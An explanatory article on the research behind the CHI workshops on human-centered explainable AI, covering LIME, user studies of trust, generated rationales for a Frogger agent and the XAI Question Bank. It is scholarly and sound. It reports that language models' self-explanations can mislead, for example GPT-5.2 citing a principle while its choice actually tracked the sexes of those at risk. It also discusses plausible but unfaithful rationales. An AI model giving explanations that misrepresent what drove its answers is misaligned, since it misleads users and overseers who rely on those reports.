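# The research behind the Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI) workshops at CHI

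## Explainable AI around 2020 and the founding of the workshop

The Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI) workshops have met every year since 2021 at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. Their organisers hold that explaining an AI system requires considering who needs the explanation, why, and in what organisation or setting, as well as showing how the system works inside.

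Explainable AI (XAI) covers research and techniques for making an AI system's behaviour or decisions understandable to people. Work on it goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. It slowed, then revived in the 2010s as deep neural networks, which even specialists find hard to understand, spread into medicine, finance and the courts. By 2020 researchers had published hundreds of papers on XAI but had not agreed on a definition of its central term.

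### Transparency, post-hoc explanation and interpretability

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The prediction comes with a very common kind of explanation, a list of the features that weighed most heavily in it, in this case sneezing and headache. The field's main terms differ according to where such a list came from.

Transparency concerns how a model works. If a model only adds up points for a few symptoms, such as sneezing and headache, a doctor could do the sum herself, and a list of those points would be the model's own arithmetic. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of transparency: a person may be able to step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, each input and parameter may have an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure may have provable properties,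 such as always arriving at the same solution.

Now suppose the model is a large neural network. A second program can still produce the two-item list by deleting symptoms from the record and checking how the prediction changes. This is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and need not describe the model's inner workings. The list looks the same on the doctor's screen, but it is now only an estimate. This raises the question of its fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output.

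Interpretability is the most loosely used of these words. Lipton found researchers using it for several distinct ideas, often without defining it. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) treats it as a property of a model, the degree to which a user can draw conclusions about its performance from particular inputs, and counts post-hoc explanation as one form of it. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "explainability" narrowly, for the reasons behind a decision. Liao and colleagues prefer a broader sense that includes anything that helps people understand the model, such as its training data and error rate. For example, a list of symptoms can't tell a doctor which patients the flu model learned from, but explainability in the broad sense includes that information.

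### What the algorithms were for

Advocates of the human-centered approach call work "algorithm-centered" when it treats explanation as a matter of revealing how a model works. The flu example itself comes from a famous piece of such work, LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain a single prediction of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the case with some of its words, image patches or symptoms missing, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most. Formally, it chooses the simple model $g$ that makes this total smallest:

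$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + C(g)$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained, and each $z$ is an altered copy of the case. The weight $w(z)$ is larger for copies nearer the original, so the first term measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near that case, and $C(g)$ penalises complexity. Because the approximation is local, the weights in $g$ that hold for this patient may not hold for the next one.

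In practice, a bad model can get good test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. A cleaned-up version scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better version from the explanations, whereas choosing by test score would have given the wrong one.

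In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, but the group was small and every student had taken a course in machine learning, so the result mostly concerns people who build or vet models. Lipton describes a case with higher stakes, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. A triage system built on the model would have taken that treatment away.

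### The complaint

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne (not the Miller who wrote with Liao), thought the field had overlooked existing research on how people explain things to one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications on the subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Three of its findings became standard references in XAI.

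People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller's example is a user who asks why a program labelled an image a spider and not a beetle. "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a good answer, though it leaves out nearly everything the program computed. Explanations are also selective, because people expect one or two causes out of a great many and choose them with predictable biases. And they are social, part of an exchange in which the explainer relies on beliefs about what the other person already knows. The flu list works poorly as a contrastive explanation. Sneezing and headache are common in both flu and colds, so they do little to explain to a doctor why the model chose flu over a cold.

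Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made a sharper charge in a companion paper, *Explainable AI*, arguing that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. The paper's title borrows the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller and his colleagues scanned the reading list of a 2017 XAI workshop. Of the 17 papers that were on topic, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one built its algorithm on such research. Ten reported no evaluation with human subjects where one would have been possible. This evidence is thin, and they called it merely illustrative. They also praised LIME, whose designers had cited no social science but had worked out what people need through a series of their own experiments. The charge therefore fits LIME, the field's best-known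 method, less well than it fits the field's general habits. Miller repeated the charge in an invited talk at a 2018 workshop, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), and by 2020 it was common.

User studies gave the complaint firmer support. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same predictions and only the presentation varied: two features or eight, with the model's coefficients visible or hidden. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its advice no more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were. Seeing coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model's large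 errors on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This effect nearly disappeared when the experimenters added a note pointing out what was unusual, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from it.

At IBM, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran a different test, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked crowd workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The aim was calibrated trust, meaning reliance on the AI when it is likely to be right and on oneself when it is not. Showing the model's confidence score improved calibration. Showing how much each attribute contributed to the prediction, much as in the flu list, had no detectable effect, but that experiment had only nine participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. Neither kind of information made the final decisions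 more accurate. An earlier study by Lai and Tan had found that explanations did raise accuracy, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the AI in that study was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so anything that made people defer to the AI more would have raised accuracy. The explanations made them defer more whether the AI was right or wrong.

Later studies had broadly similar results. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, 2021) found no robust gain in trust from interpretability in experiments with 1,511 people. Telling people how the predictions had turned out increased trust more, and more reliably. In the user study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

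This evidence supports the human-centered argument that exposing a model's workings does not reliably help the people who use it. It does not show that explanations designed around a particular user's question work better, because neither the apartment study nor the income study compared one with an algorithmic explanation. Both studies also relied on crowd workers doing tasks that had little to do with their own jobs, a setting that a human-centered critic would distrust.

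### The 2021 proposal

In *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Mara and colleagues started from the "inmates" charge and proposed a workshop to work out an alternative. The workshop had eight organisers. Upol Ehsan, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech with a background in philosophy and engineering, and Philipp Wintersberger, who studied trust in automation at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Bavaria, contributed equally to the proposal. Mark Riedl, also at Georgia Tech, worked on storytelling and explainable AI, and Liao worked on explainable AI and conversational agents. Andreas Riener ran driving-simulator laboratories at Ingolstadt. Martina Mara was professor of robopsychology at the Johannes Kepler University Linz, where Marc Streit was professor of visual data science. Sandra Wachter studied the law and ethics of data at the Oxford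 Internet Institute.

The proposal is based on three questions about an explanation: who it is for, why they want it, and where they will use it, meaning in which field and organisation. An engineer who works on an automated car, for example, needs a different explanation than its passenger does. Liao and colleagues had found that users seek explanations to make better decisions, judge what the AI can do, adapt how they use it, and improve it. The first two questions come largely from the organisers' 2020 papers. Ehsan and Riedl's paper described a reflective approach, which drew on their earlier work generating plain-language reasons for a program's moves, and Liao and colleagues' paper presented a bank of user questions. Social transparency, a related idea that involves showing users how other people handled an AI's advice, appeared in 2021.

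The organisers used "operationalizing" to mean turning these perspectives into things others can use, such as frameworks for analysis, design guidelines, and evaluation methods that carry over from one setting to another. They did not mean settling on one definition, and here they drew on the social construction of technology. This theory from the 1980s holds that different social groups interpret the same technology differently ("interpretive flexibility") until, sometimes, one interpretation prevails ("closure"). AI researchers, policymakers and practitioners were all using "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency", often interchangeably and with different meanings. The organisers judged the field far from closure and saw no need to force it.

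Operationalizing a concept usually means fixing how to measure it, and the organisers wanted transferable methods. But if the value of an explanation depends on who uses it, why and where, a standard measure may miss what matters. The organisers listed the pitfalls of standard metrics among their guiding questions and left the matter for the workshop to discuss.

The proposal's clearest borrowing from outside the Georgia Tech and IBM papers is the concern about over-trust. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had long worried about pilots and drivers who rely too much on automation. The proposal applies this concern to XAI, suggesting that scepticism towards an AI's decision may be worth more than unlimited trust where safety is at stake. An explanation that only increases trust could then do harm, which fits the results of Zhang and colleagues. The proposal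 also takes an example from automated driving, a 2020 study by Wintersberger, Riener and others in which potential passengers chose which objects on the road an explanation should mention.

The organisers drew on law for a reason to explain decisions at all, citing European policy documents to support the view that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it. Wachter had already co-written *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which separates transparency from post-hoc interpretation and asks to whom explanations will be "accessible, comprehensible, and useful". The organisers drew on psychology for measures of users' satisfaction and mental models. Visualization was represented among the organisers but is less evident in their argument.

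Because of the pandemic, the workshop was virtual, with two three-hour sessions planned for 8 and 9 May 2021. The organisers planned pre-recorded talks and panels for the first day and mostly group work for the second, with a Discord server for discussion before and after. They expected about 30 participants, but more than 100 came, from over 14 countries. Of more than 50 submissions, 24 were accepted. Tim Miller was an invited speaker.

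### The series to 2026

For the second workshop, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Wintersberger et al., 2022) added a fourth question, *when*. A physician may have no time for an explanation during a shift but find one useful afterwards. The paper also took up concerns participants had raised the year before, that companies could use explanations to induce over-trust or for "ethics washing", to appear more responsible than they are. The 2023 workshop turned to remedies, including designs that resist such manipulation.

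As the technology shifted to large language models, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* whether "opening the black box" was still a realistic goal. The full title of *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) lists the fifth workshop's themes: participatory civic AI, benchmarks for language models, "XAI hallucinations" and responsible AI audits.

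The sixth workshop met in Barcelona in April 2026, and the CHI 2026 programme lists it as "Re-examining XAI in the Era of Agentic AI". The flu model gives one output, which a user can ask about. An AI agent plans many steps, uses tools that have effects in the world, and coordinates with other systems, so its user needs to understand the chain of actions it might set off, the risks along the way, and why a reply is taking so long. The organisers wrote that "even our expanded HCXAI frameworks struggle with these new demands."

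## Explainable to whom? Generated rationales and the reflective approach

When Ehsan and Riedl named the human-centered approach in 2020, they argued that explainable AI always raises the question "explainable to whom?" They had come to this question through a small technical project that generated plain-English reasons for the moves of a program playing the arcade game Frogger.

### Translating moves into reasons

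In Frogger, the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river, jumping from log to log. The researchers used an agent that learned the game by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much future reward action $a$ should bring in situation $s$. This estimate is called the Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A literal explanation of any move would be that it had the highest Q-value, which is true but useless to most people.

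In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining a move with a sentence worded as if a person had made it. They treated this as translating the game's states and actions, written as strings of symbols, into English. A translation program needs matched examples, so 12 people played the game while thinking aloud and then assigned their remarks to particular moves. This gave 225 pairs of actions and reasons.

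The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that imitated the players' remarks and could produce a fitting sentence for any combination of starting position, move and resulting position. The grammar supplied training sentences and correct answers for testing. The researchers then trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation. The encoder turns the string of symbols into a list of numbers, and the decoder uses that list to write a sentence one word at a time.

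The researchers held back a fifth of the examples for testing. They matched each sentence the network wrote to the closest sentence in the grammar and counted it as correct if that closest sentence came from the right rule. Accuracy was between 69% and 80% on three maps with different numbers of obstacles, compared with 17% to 20% for a baseline that always used the most common rule. But "accuracy" here means that the sentence fit the situation as human players would have described it. It doesn't measure fidelity, because the correct answers came from the players' remarks and not from anything the Q-learning agent computed.

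Next, 53 crowd workers imagined being trapped under a protective dome while robots fetched their food in a redrawn version of Frogger. Three robots made identical moves, but one gave generated rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. The robot with rationales got the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the one with numbers got the most last-place rankings. One participant wrote that the robot with rationales "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Since the other two gave no reasons in words, the result shows that people like having a reason, but not that they would prefer a rationale to a plain-English account of what the agent had actually computed.

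In the second phase, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and collected more than 2,000 pairs from 60 players (*Automated Rationale Generation*, 2019). The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud. Speech recognition transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text.

They trained two versions of the network. The "focused view" received a 7-by-7 window around the frog, which was all the Q-learning agent needed to play well. The "complete view" received the whole board, including things the agent did not take into account. For the same move to the right, the focused-view rationale began "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and explained the move as a way to avoid them. The complete-view rationale began "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this left more time to react to a car from either side.

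In the first of two user studies, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' remarks, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human remark. Half of the participants saw focused-view rationales and half complete-view ones. They rated each rationale on whether it gave them confidence in the frog, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. Rationales from both versions of the network rated clearly higher than the random remarks but lower than the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that random remarks were a weak baseline, and that beating them shows only that the rationales were not nonsense.

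In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly. They favored the complete view by 48 to 15 on confidence, by 46 to 17 as the style they would want from a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for a robot that had done something unexpected. Participants said that version seemed to plan ahead. One thought that knowing the plan "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier", and another wanted to "fix a problem within that reasoning".

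Human players made the moves in both studies, so there was no AI decision to check the rationales against. Even if the Q-learning agent had made the moves, the plan that people hoped to inspect would have existed only in the rationale, which a separate network wrote partly from information the agent never used. People therefore placed more trust in the version that was less connected to the agent.

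### The argument of the 2020 paper

Ehsan and Riedl used the two phases as a case study of how a technology and researchers' knowledge of its users develop together. For example, comments from the 53 people in the first phase suggested what to measure in the second. Ehsan and Riedl compared the process to replacing a blurred photograph with a sharper one, in which other people become visible in the background.

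They start from the idea that an explanation has to be useful to the person who receives it. A table of Q-values, however faithful, isn't useful to most people. Recipients also differ in their knowledge, jobs and values. There was some sign of this in the Frogger studies, where people familiar with computing differed from the rest in their comments on confidence and understandability.

Ehsan and Riedl then extended the argument from individuals to groups, since hospitals and companies use AI in teams whose members answer to one another. They reported from ongoing work that an organisation's culture strongly affects whether people feel able to act on a machine's recommendation, however well the system explains it in technical terms. If the argument is right, explainability can't be a property of the model alone. They asked whether the "ability" in "explainability" belongs to the model, to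 the person interpreting it, or to something the two produce together.

The first two premises are enough for this conclusion, and they are hard to dispute. Similarly, whether a text is readable depends partly on the reader. But the conclusion doesn't make the model's inner workings less important, and Ehsan and Riedl said that models deserved the attention researchers gave them. They also suggested, more boldly, that understanding the social setting may matter as much as the explanation technology. That suggestion depends on the premise about organisations, for which the paper offers the least evidence.

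### Agre's four steps and the radiologists

To act on this argument, Ehsan and Riedl turned to critical technical practice, a method that the AI researcher Philip Agre set out in 1997. It has four steps:

1. Identify the core metaphors and assumptions of a field.
2. Notice what they push to the margins.
3. Bring those things to the centre.
4. Build technology that embodies them.

Agre had used the method to challenge the view that intelligence is abstract reasoning inside a head. That view neglected bodies and their surroundings, and focusing on them helped start a line of AI research on "situated action".

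Ehsan and Riedl questioned two assumptions in XAI. One was that explainability is a problem about models, which leaves out the person receiving the explanation. The other was that an explanation should win trust by getting people to accept the AI's output. This leaves out reasonable doubt, which people need because no model is always right.

Ehsan and Riedl's main example is a large American hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists read their cases. A poor order could delay a report or cause a trauma patient to be overlooked. Ehsan and Riedl asked whether the system's explanations should sometimes make radiologists question the order instead of persuading them to follow it, and they drew on three traditions from design research to answer this.

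Reflective design, which they took from Phoebe Sengers and colleagues, tries to make people aware of their unconscious assumptions so that they can choose whether to keep them. In the hospital, the designers would have to notice that they had been treating agreement with the AI as success. Participatory design gives users a share of power at every stage of the work, so radiologists would help decide what an explanation is for as well as how it looks. Value-sensitive design investigates the values of everyone a system affects and looks for conflicts among them. Its practitioners use prompts called Envisioning Cards to start discussions about these values. In the hospital, the values of the administration, the insurance industry and the radiologists might conflict. An administrator might care most about the number of cases read per shift, while a radiologist wants time for the doubtful ones.

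Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that the scenario leaves the hardest questions open. They didn't know how to evaluate an explanation meant to provoke thought, or which cases call for acceptance and which for doubt. Doubt takes time, and a radiologist who questions every position on the list loses the benefit of having the list. Calibrated trust, which Zhang and colleagues had measured at IBM, could serve as a standard because it allows for both acceptance and doubt. The paper also stops before Agre's fourth step, because it doesn't describe a system built to encourage doubt. Ehsan and Riedl warned that such work would be slow, because researchers would have to earn the cooperation of groups like radiologists on those groups' own terms.

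### Plausibility and fidelity

The most serious objection to rationale generation is that a rationale can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people and satisfies them, without being faithful to the system. Both the 2017 and 2019 papers acknowledge that rationales need not reveal how the agent really decides. But rationales are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow, and the researchers recommended adding other kinds of explanation where people need more accuracy.

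They also had a philosophical defence. People are often unaware of what causes their own behaviour and give plausible reasons when asked, yet we still learn something from those reasons. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a colleague's reasons are useful largely because they help us predict what she will do next, and the same person supplies both the reasons and the actions. In the Frogger project, one network wrote sentences in the style of human players while a different algorithm learned to play. Neither paper tested whether rationales helped anyone predict the agent's next move. The disclaimers appeared in the papers but not on the screen, where a user would need them.

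Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on large language models, which can write reasons for their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the guess. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

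$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy, and NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain". If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 0.3.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, so they carried information about what drove the answers. But between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

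Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This counts against the Frogger design, in which a separate network generates the explanation. It is more encouraging for systems that explain themselves, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the faithfulness of such explanations remains doubtful, partly because asking a model to explain its answer may change how it reaches that answer. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' test were also language models, so it has yet to be shown that people would benefit as much.

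### From a game to an organisation

Frogger seems an odd basis for claims about hospitals and companies, because its single player has no colleagues and faces no consequences. Ehsan and Riedl anticipated this objection and replied that trying out explanations in critical settings would be risky before understanding how people react to them. They saw a controlled study as the safe first step towards later fieldwork.

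This is a good reason to begin with a game, but the Frogger studies aren't evidence about organisations, because no participant shared a decision with anyone or had to answer for one. The 2020 paper's claims about organisations come from brief references to unfinished work and from two scenarios, the radiologists and a purchasing decision that became the starting point for social transparency. Its claim that people with different backgrounds need different explanations was easier to test, and most of the same group later tested it.

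### Who trusts the numbers?

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 crowd workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. The study reused the scenario of the dome and the three robots, but this time a trained Q-learning agent made the moves. The numerical robot displayed its Q-values with no indication of what they were or which action each belonged to. After watching six videos of the robots succeeding and failing, participants ranked the robots on understandability, confidence, intelligence, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance, and explained their rankings in writing.

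Overall, participants preferred the robot that gave rationales. The odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times as great for that robot as for the one that announced its moves, and 2.66 times as great for the announcing robot as for the one that gave numbers. AI students, for whom the rationales were not designed, preferred them to bare announcements on all five measures. But among people without an AI background, this preference was statistically significant only for friendliness. Many of them valued the announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said, a use the researchers had not intended.

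Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons. The AI students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the announcing one but ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed they could use the numbers for debugging, although Q-values show only which action the agent rates highest, not why. The other group showed no significant preference on intelligence, but some of its members were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

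This is better evidence on the "who" question than the hint in the Frogger comments, but it has limits. Ehsan and colleagues could not randomly assign people an AI background, and students may differ from crowd workers in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. Participants also ranked robots without having to act on anything, so the study shows only what they said they trusted. Evidence of over-reliance would have to show people following bad advice.

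Ehsan and Riedl (2021) had already generalized from this experiment in *Explainability Pitfalls*. An explainability pitfall is a harm that an explanation causes without anyone intending or expecting it, such as misplaced trust or an exaggerated view of what the AI can do. It differs from a "dark pattern", a design meant to trick people, although one can become the other. For example, a company that knows numbers impress people could display invented ones. The Frogger rationales are plausibly a pitfall too, since some participants hoped to repair reasoning that the agent did not have.

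Pitfalls appear only once people use an explanation, so Ehsan and Riedl called for more studies with varied users. They also suggested explanations that slow people down, for example by prompting them to consider what would have happened in a slightly different situation. A related idea, seamful design, deliberately reveals some of a system's gaps and limits. In an example from *The Who in XAI*, a loan officer in South Asia learns that the AI was trained on North American data and might then overrule its rejection of a wealthy farmer with an unusual income. Neither paper tested whether these remedies work.

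Ehsan and Riedl also proposed training designers and users to recognise pitfalls. The experiment suggests that ordinary technical training won't be enough. The AI students saw the most meaning in the unlabelled numbers, even though they had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning.

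## The XAI Question Bank: explanations as answers to users' questions

While Ehsan and Riedl were arguing that explainability depends on the recipient, Liao and colleagues were studying the user-experience designers at IBM who had to decide what a recipient would see. These designers find out what users need, learn from engineers what is feasible, and design the screen. *Questioning the AI* reports interviews with 20 of them. To guide the interviews, Liao and colleagues wrote a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system, then expanded it into the XAI Question Bank.

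### Needs written as questions

If an explanation answers a question, a designer can write down a user's need for explanation as the question they would ask. A doctor looking at the flu prediction might want to know why the model chose flu, how often it is wrong, or which patients it learned from. "The doctor needs transparency" covers all of these but is too vague for an engineer to build from. The doctor may also ask different questions at different times, so knowing her job isn't enough to predict what she will need.

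Researchers had organised explanations by question since the early expert systems. The closest model for the bank was Brian Lim and Anind Dey's work on context-aware applications, which act on what they sense about a user's situation. Lim and Dey gave crowd workers scenarios about these applications, collected their questions and sorted them into "intelligibility types". The types covered the system's input, output, reasoning (how, why, why not, what else, what if) and certainty, and how to control it. Lim and Dey then built a toolkit that generated explanations of these types.

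Liao and colleagues borrowed several of Lim and Dey's question types. Lim and Dey had started from people's questions, but Liao and colleagues started from existing explanation methods and asked which questions each could answer. They wanted the list to represent what was technically available, so that the interviews would show where it fell short.

### From methods to nine categories

They began with a published classification of explanation methods and regrouped the methods by what a user would see, ignoring differences between algorithms that produce the same kind of explanation. The four resulting groups are methods that describe the whole model, methods that explain one prediction, methods that show how the prediction changes when the case changes, and methods that present example cases.

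Liao and colleagues took How, Why, Why not and What if directly from Lim and Dey, but some methods answered questions that these did not cover. Some find the smallest change to a case that would produce a different prediction, which they called "How to be that". Others find how much a case could change without altering the prediction, which they called "How to still be this". They also added Input, Output and Performance because they define explainability broadly. Four other XAI experts reviewed the mapping. The table below applies the nine categories to the flu model.

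| Category | Question about the flu model | A way to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide who has the flu? | Rank the features that matter most across all patients |
| Why | Why does it predict flu for this patient? | List the symptoms that weighed most in this prediction, as LIME does |
| Why not | Why didn't it predict a cold? | Identify the symptoms whose presence or absence ruled out a cold |
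| What if | What would it predict if she had no headache? | Change that feature and show the new prediction |
| How to be that | What would have to differ for it to predict a cold? | Show a very similar patient for whom it predicted a cold |
| How to still be this | What could differ without changing the prediction? | Give a rule that guarantees a flu prediction |
| Input | Which patients did it learn from? | Document the source, size and gaps of the training data |
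| Output | What does its score mean, and how should I use it? | Describe the output and its place in the doctor's work |
| Performance | How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Report error rates and known weaknesses |

One method can answer several questions. A decision tree that approximates the whole model answers "How", and tracing one patient's path through it may also answer "Why", though the tree may not match the model for that patient. "Why not" and "How to be that" often share a method, since the symptom that ruled out a cold is also one that would have to change for the model to predict a cold.

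### The boot cut and the skinny cut

One designer's complaint about LIME illustrates the difference between Why and Why not questions. If a model predicted that an item of clothing wouldn't sell, she said, LIME would identify its boot cut as the reason, "but would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

Suppose the model gives a pair of trousers a 20% chance of selling in a boot cut, 70% in a straight cut and 20% in a skinny cut. LIME compares the boot-cut version with altered copies. If half of those copies are straight and half skinny, they average 45%, so the boot cut gets a weight of about minus 25 percentage points and probably tops LIME's list of features. That is a fair answer to "Why won't these sell?" But a shop that switched to a skinny cut because of this answer would gain nothing, since the model also gives that cut a 20% chance.

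The tool can answer the designer's question only if she specifies which alternative she has in mind. It can then enter "skinny" in the record and rerun the model, which gives a What if explanation. Liao and colleagues concluded that explanations should be interactive because the model often has no information about the outcome a user expected instead. But even an interactive answer only describes the model's behavior, which may not match the market. If the training data contained few skinny trousers, the 20% might be badly wrong, so a careful buyer would also need to ask about Input and Performance.

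### What the designers reported

The practitioners worked on 16 AI products, mostly for analysis and decision support. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, each listed the questions that a product's users asked, or would ask, about the AI. They then went through cards showing the categories, said which questions they had encountered, and ranked the cards by priority if there was time. Because they listed their own questions first, they were less likely to just repeat what was on the cards.

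Liao and colleagues collected 170 user questions from about 1,000 minutes of interviews. Of these, 124 fitted the nine categories and 46 did not. They set aside 22 of the 46 as too specific to one product, such as a request for a summary of an article. From the other 24, they identified five new forms of question: how the system will change, how a user can change it, why the system uses a certain feature or kind of data, what a technical term means, and what other people's experience with the system has been.

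The categories therefore covered 73% of all the questions, or 84% excluding the product-specific ones. That is a good result for a list derived from algorithms, but a question counted as covered if it merely fit a category. The question about the skinny cut would count as covered even though it couldn't be answered with LIME.

"Why" questions often ranked at the top and came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. Performance questions repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers doubted that lay users could interpret an accuracy figure and worried that accuracy in daily use would differ from accuracy on test data. The "What if" category and the two "How to be" categories also ranked low, with only three user questions among them. But few commercial products offered such explanations, and several designers saw uses for them once the cards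 introduced the idea.

Users mostly wanted explanations so they could act. A designer of a supply-chain tool said that the reason for a predicted delay determines the next step. Nobody can do anything about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. A designer of a tool for doctors said that doctors disliked a system that laid out its reasoning and left them to accept or reject it. The doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that decision.

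The new question about other people's experience led Liao and colleagues to suggest "social explanations", which would tell a user about other users' actions and outcomes. A designer working on a chatbot had proposed telling users "this is what other people do". The evidence for this need was slight, only a few remarks among 170 questions. But the algorithmic list did have a real gap, because a model does not store what other users did with its predictions. Work on social transparency developed the idea a year later.

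### Asking users directly

Liao and colleagues acknowledged that designers had spoken for users and that all the designers worked for one company. These limitations matter most for the rankings, where performance may have come last because designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures rather than because users didn't care about errors.

A follow-up project put the questions to users themselves. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, proposed a procedure with four steps:

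1. Ask users what they want to know about the AI, and why.
2. Group the questions and decide which matter most.
3. Have designers and engineers choose methods together, using an updated table of questions and methods.
4. Design the screen, check it against the users' reasons for asking, and revise it.

They tried it on a system that predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses, four of them from the technology company, asked 54 questions. All nine asked Why, six asked how to lower a patient's risk (How to be that), five asked about the training data and four about performance. The team's priorities now included two kinds of question that had ranked low in the interviews with designers. Nine people are too few to overturn a ranking, and the interviewers had asked participants what questions the system should answer for them to trust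 it, which encourages questions about data and errors. Still, the result supports the suspicion that the designers had underestimated users' interest in performance.

The hospital case also shows how much work remains after a team picks a method from the table. To answer the "How to be that" question, the team used an algorithm that finds the changes that would most reduce the predicted risk. Its first list included past emergency visits and mood disorders, which gave a doctor little to act on. The engineers then excluded features that nobody could change. With advice from medical experts, the team linked other features to practical help, such as vaccination for pneumonia risk. They needed that advice because a change that lowers the predicted risk doesn't always make the patient healthier.

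Clinicians also wanted to know which patients the system handled badly. The engineers doubted that they could describe such groups reliably, so the team displayed the uncertainty of each prediction, which is useful but doesn't identify those groups. Liao and colleagues kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so readers can't tell from this case whether clinicians made better decisions with the system.

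The approach has since reached designers in other fields. In *Explainable AI Design Cards*, Bryan-Kinns (2026) names *Questioning the AI* as one of three sources for a card kit, along with a manifesto on explainable AI for the arts and a review of evaluation methods. The kit follows a similar sequence, in which designers find out what users need the AI for, then what explanations they need, and then choose a strategy and a screen design for each explanation.

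### Questions that no algorithm suggested

Researchers who start with a list derived from algorithms still use it to sort what real users tell them, so asking users does not remove the list's bias. Two later studies looked for questions missing from the list.

For *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues watched 12 art historians use an AI image-search tool on museum collections for their own research. The participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes each, and nobody prompted them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then compared the participants' remarks with the bank's 49 questions and added 11 more. Some were about the results, such as which museum a painting came from. Others were about who was responsible for the system and whether it learned from the user's actions. A new category covered the interface, with questions such as what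 a button does.

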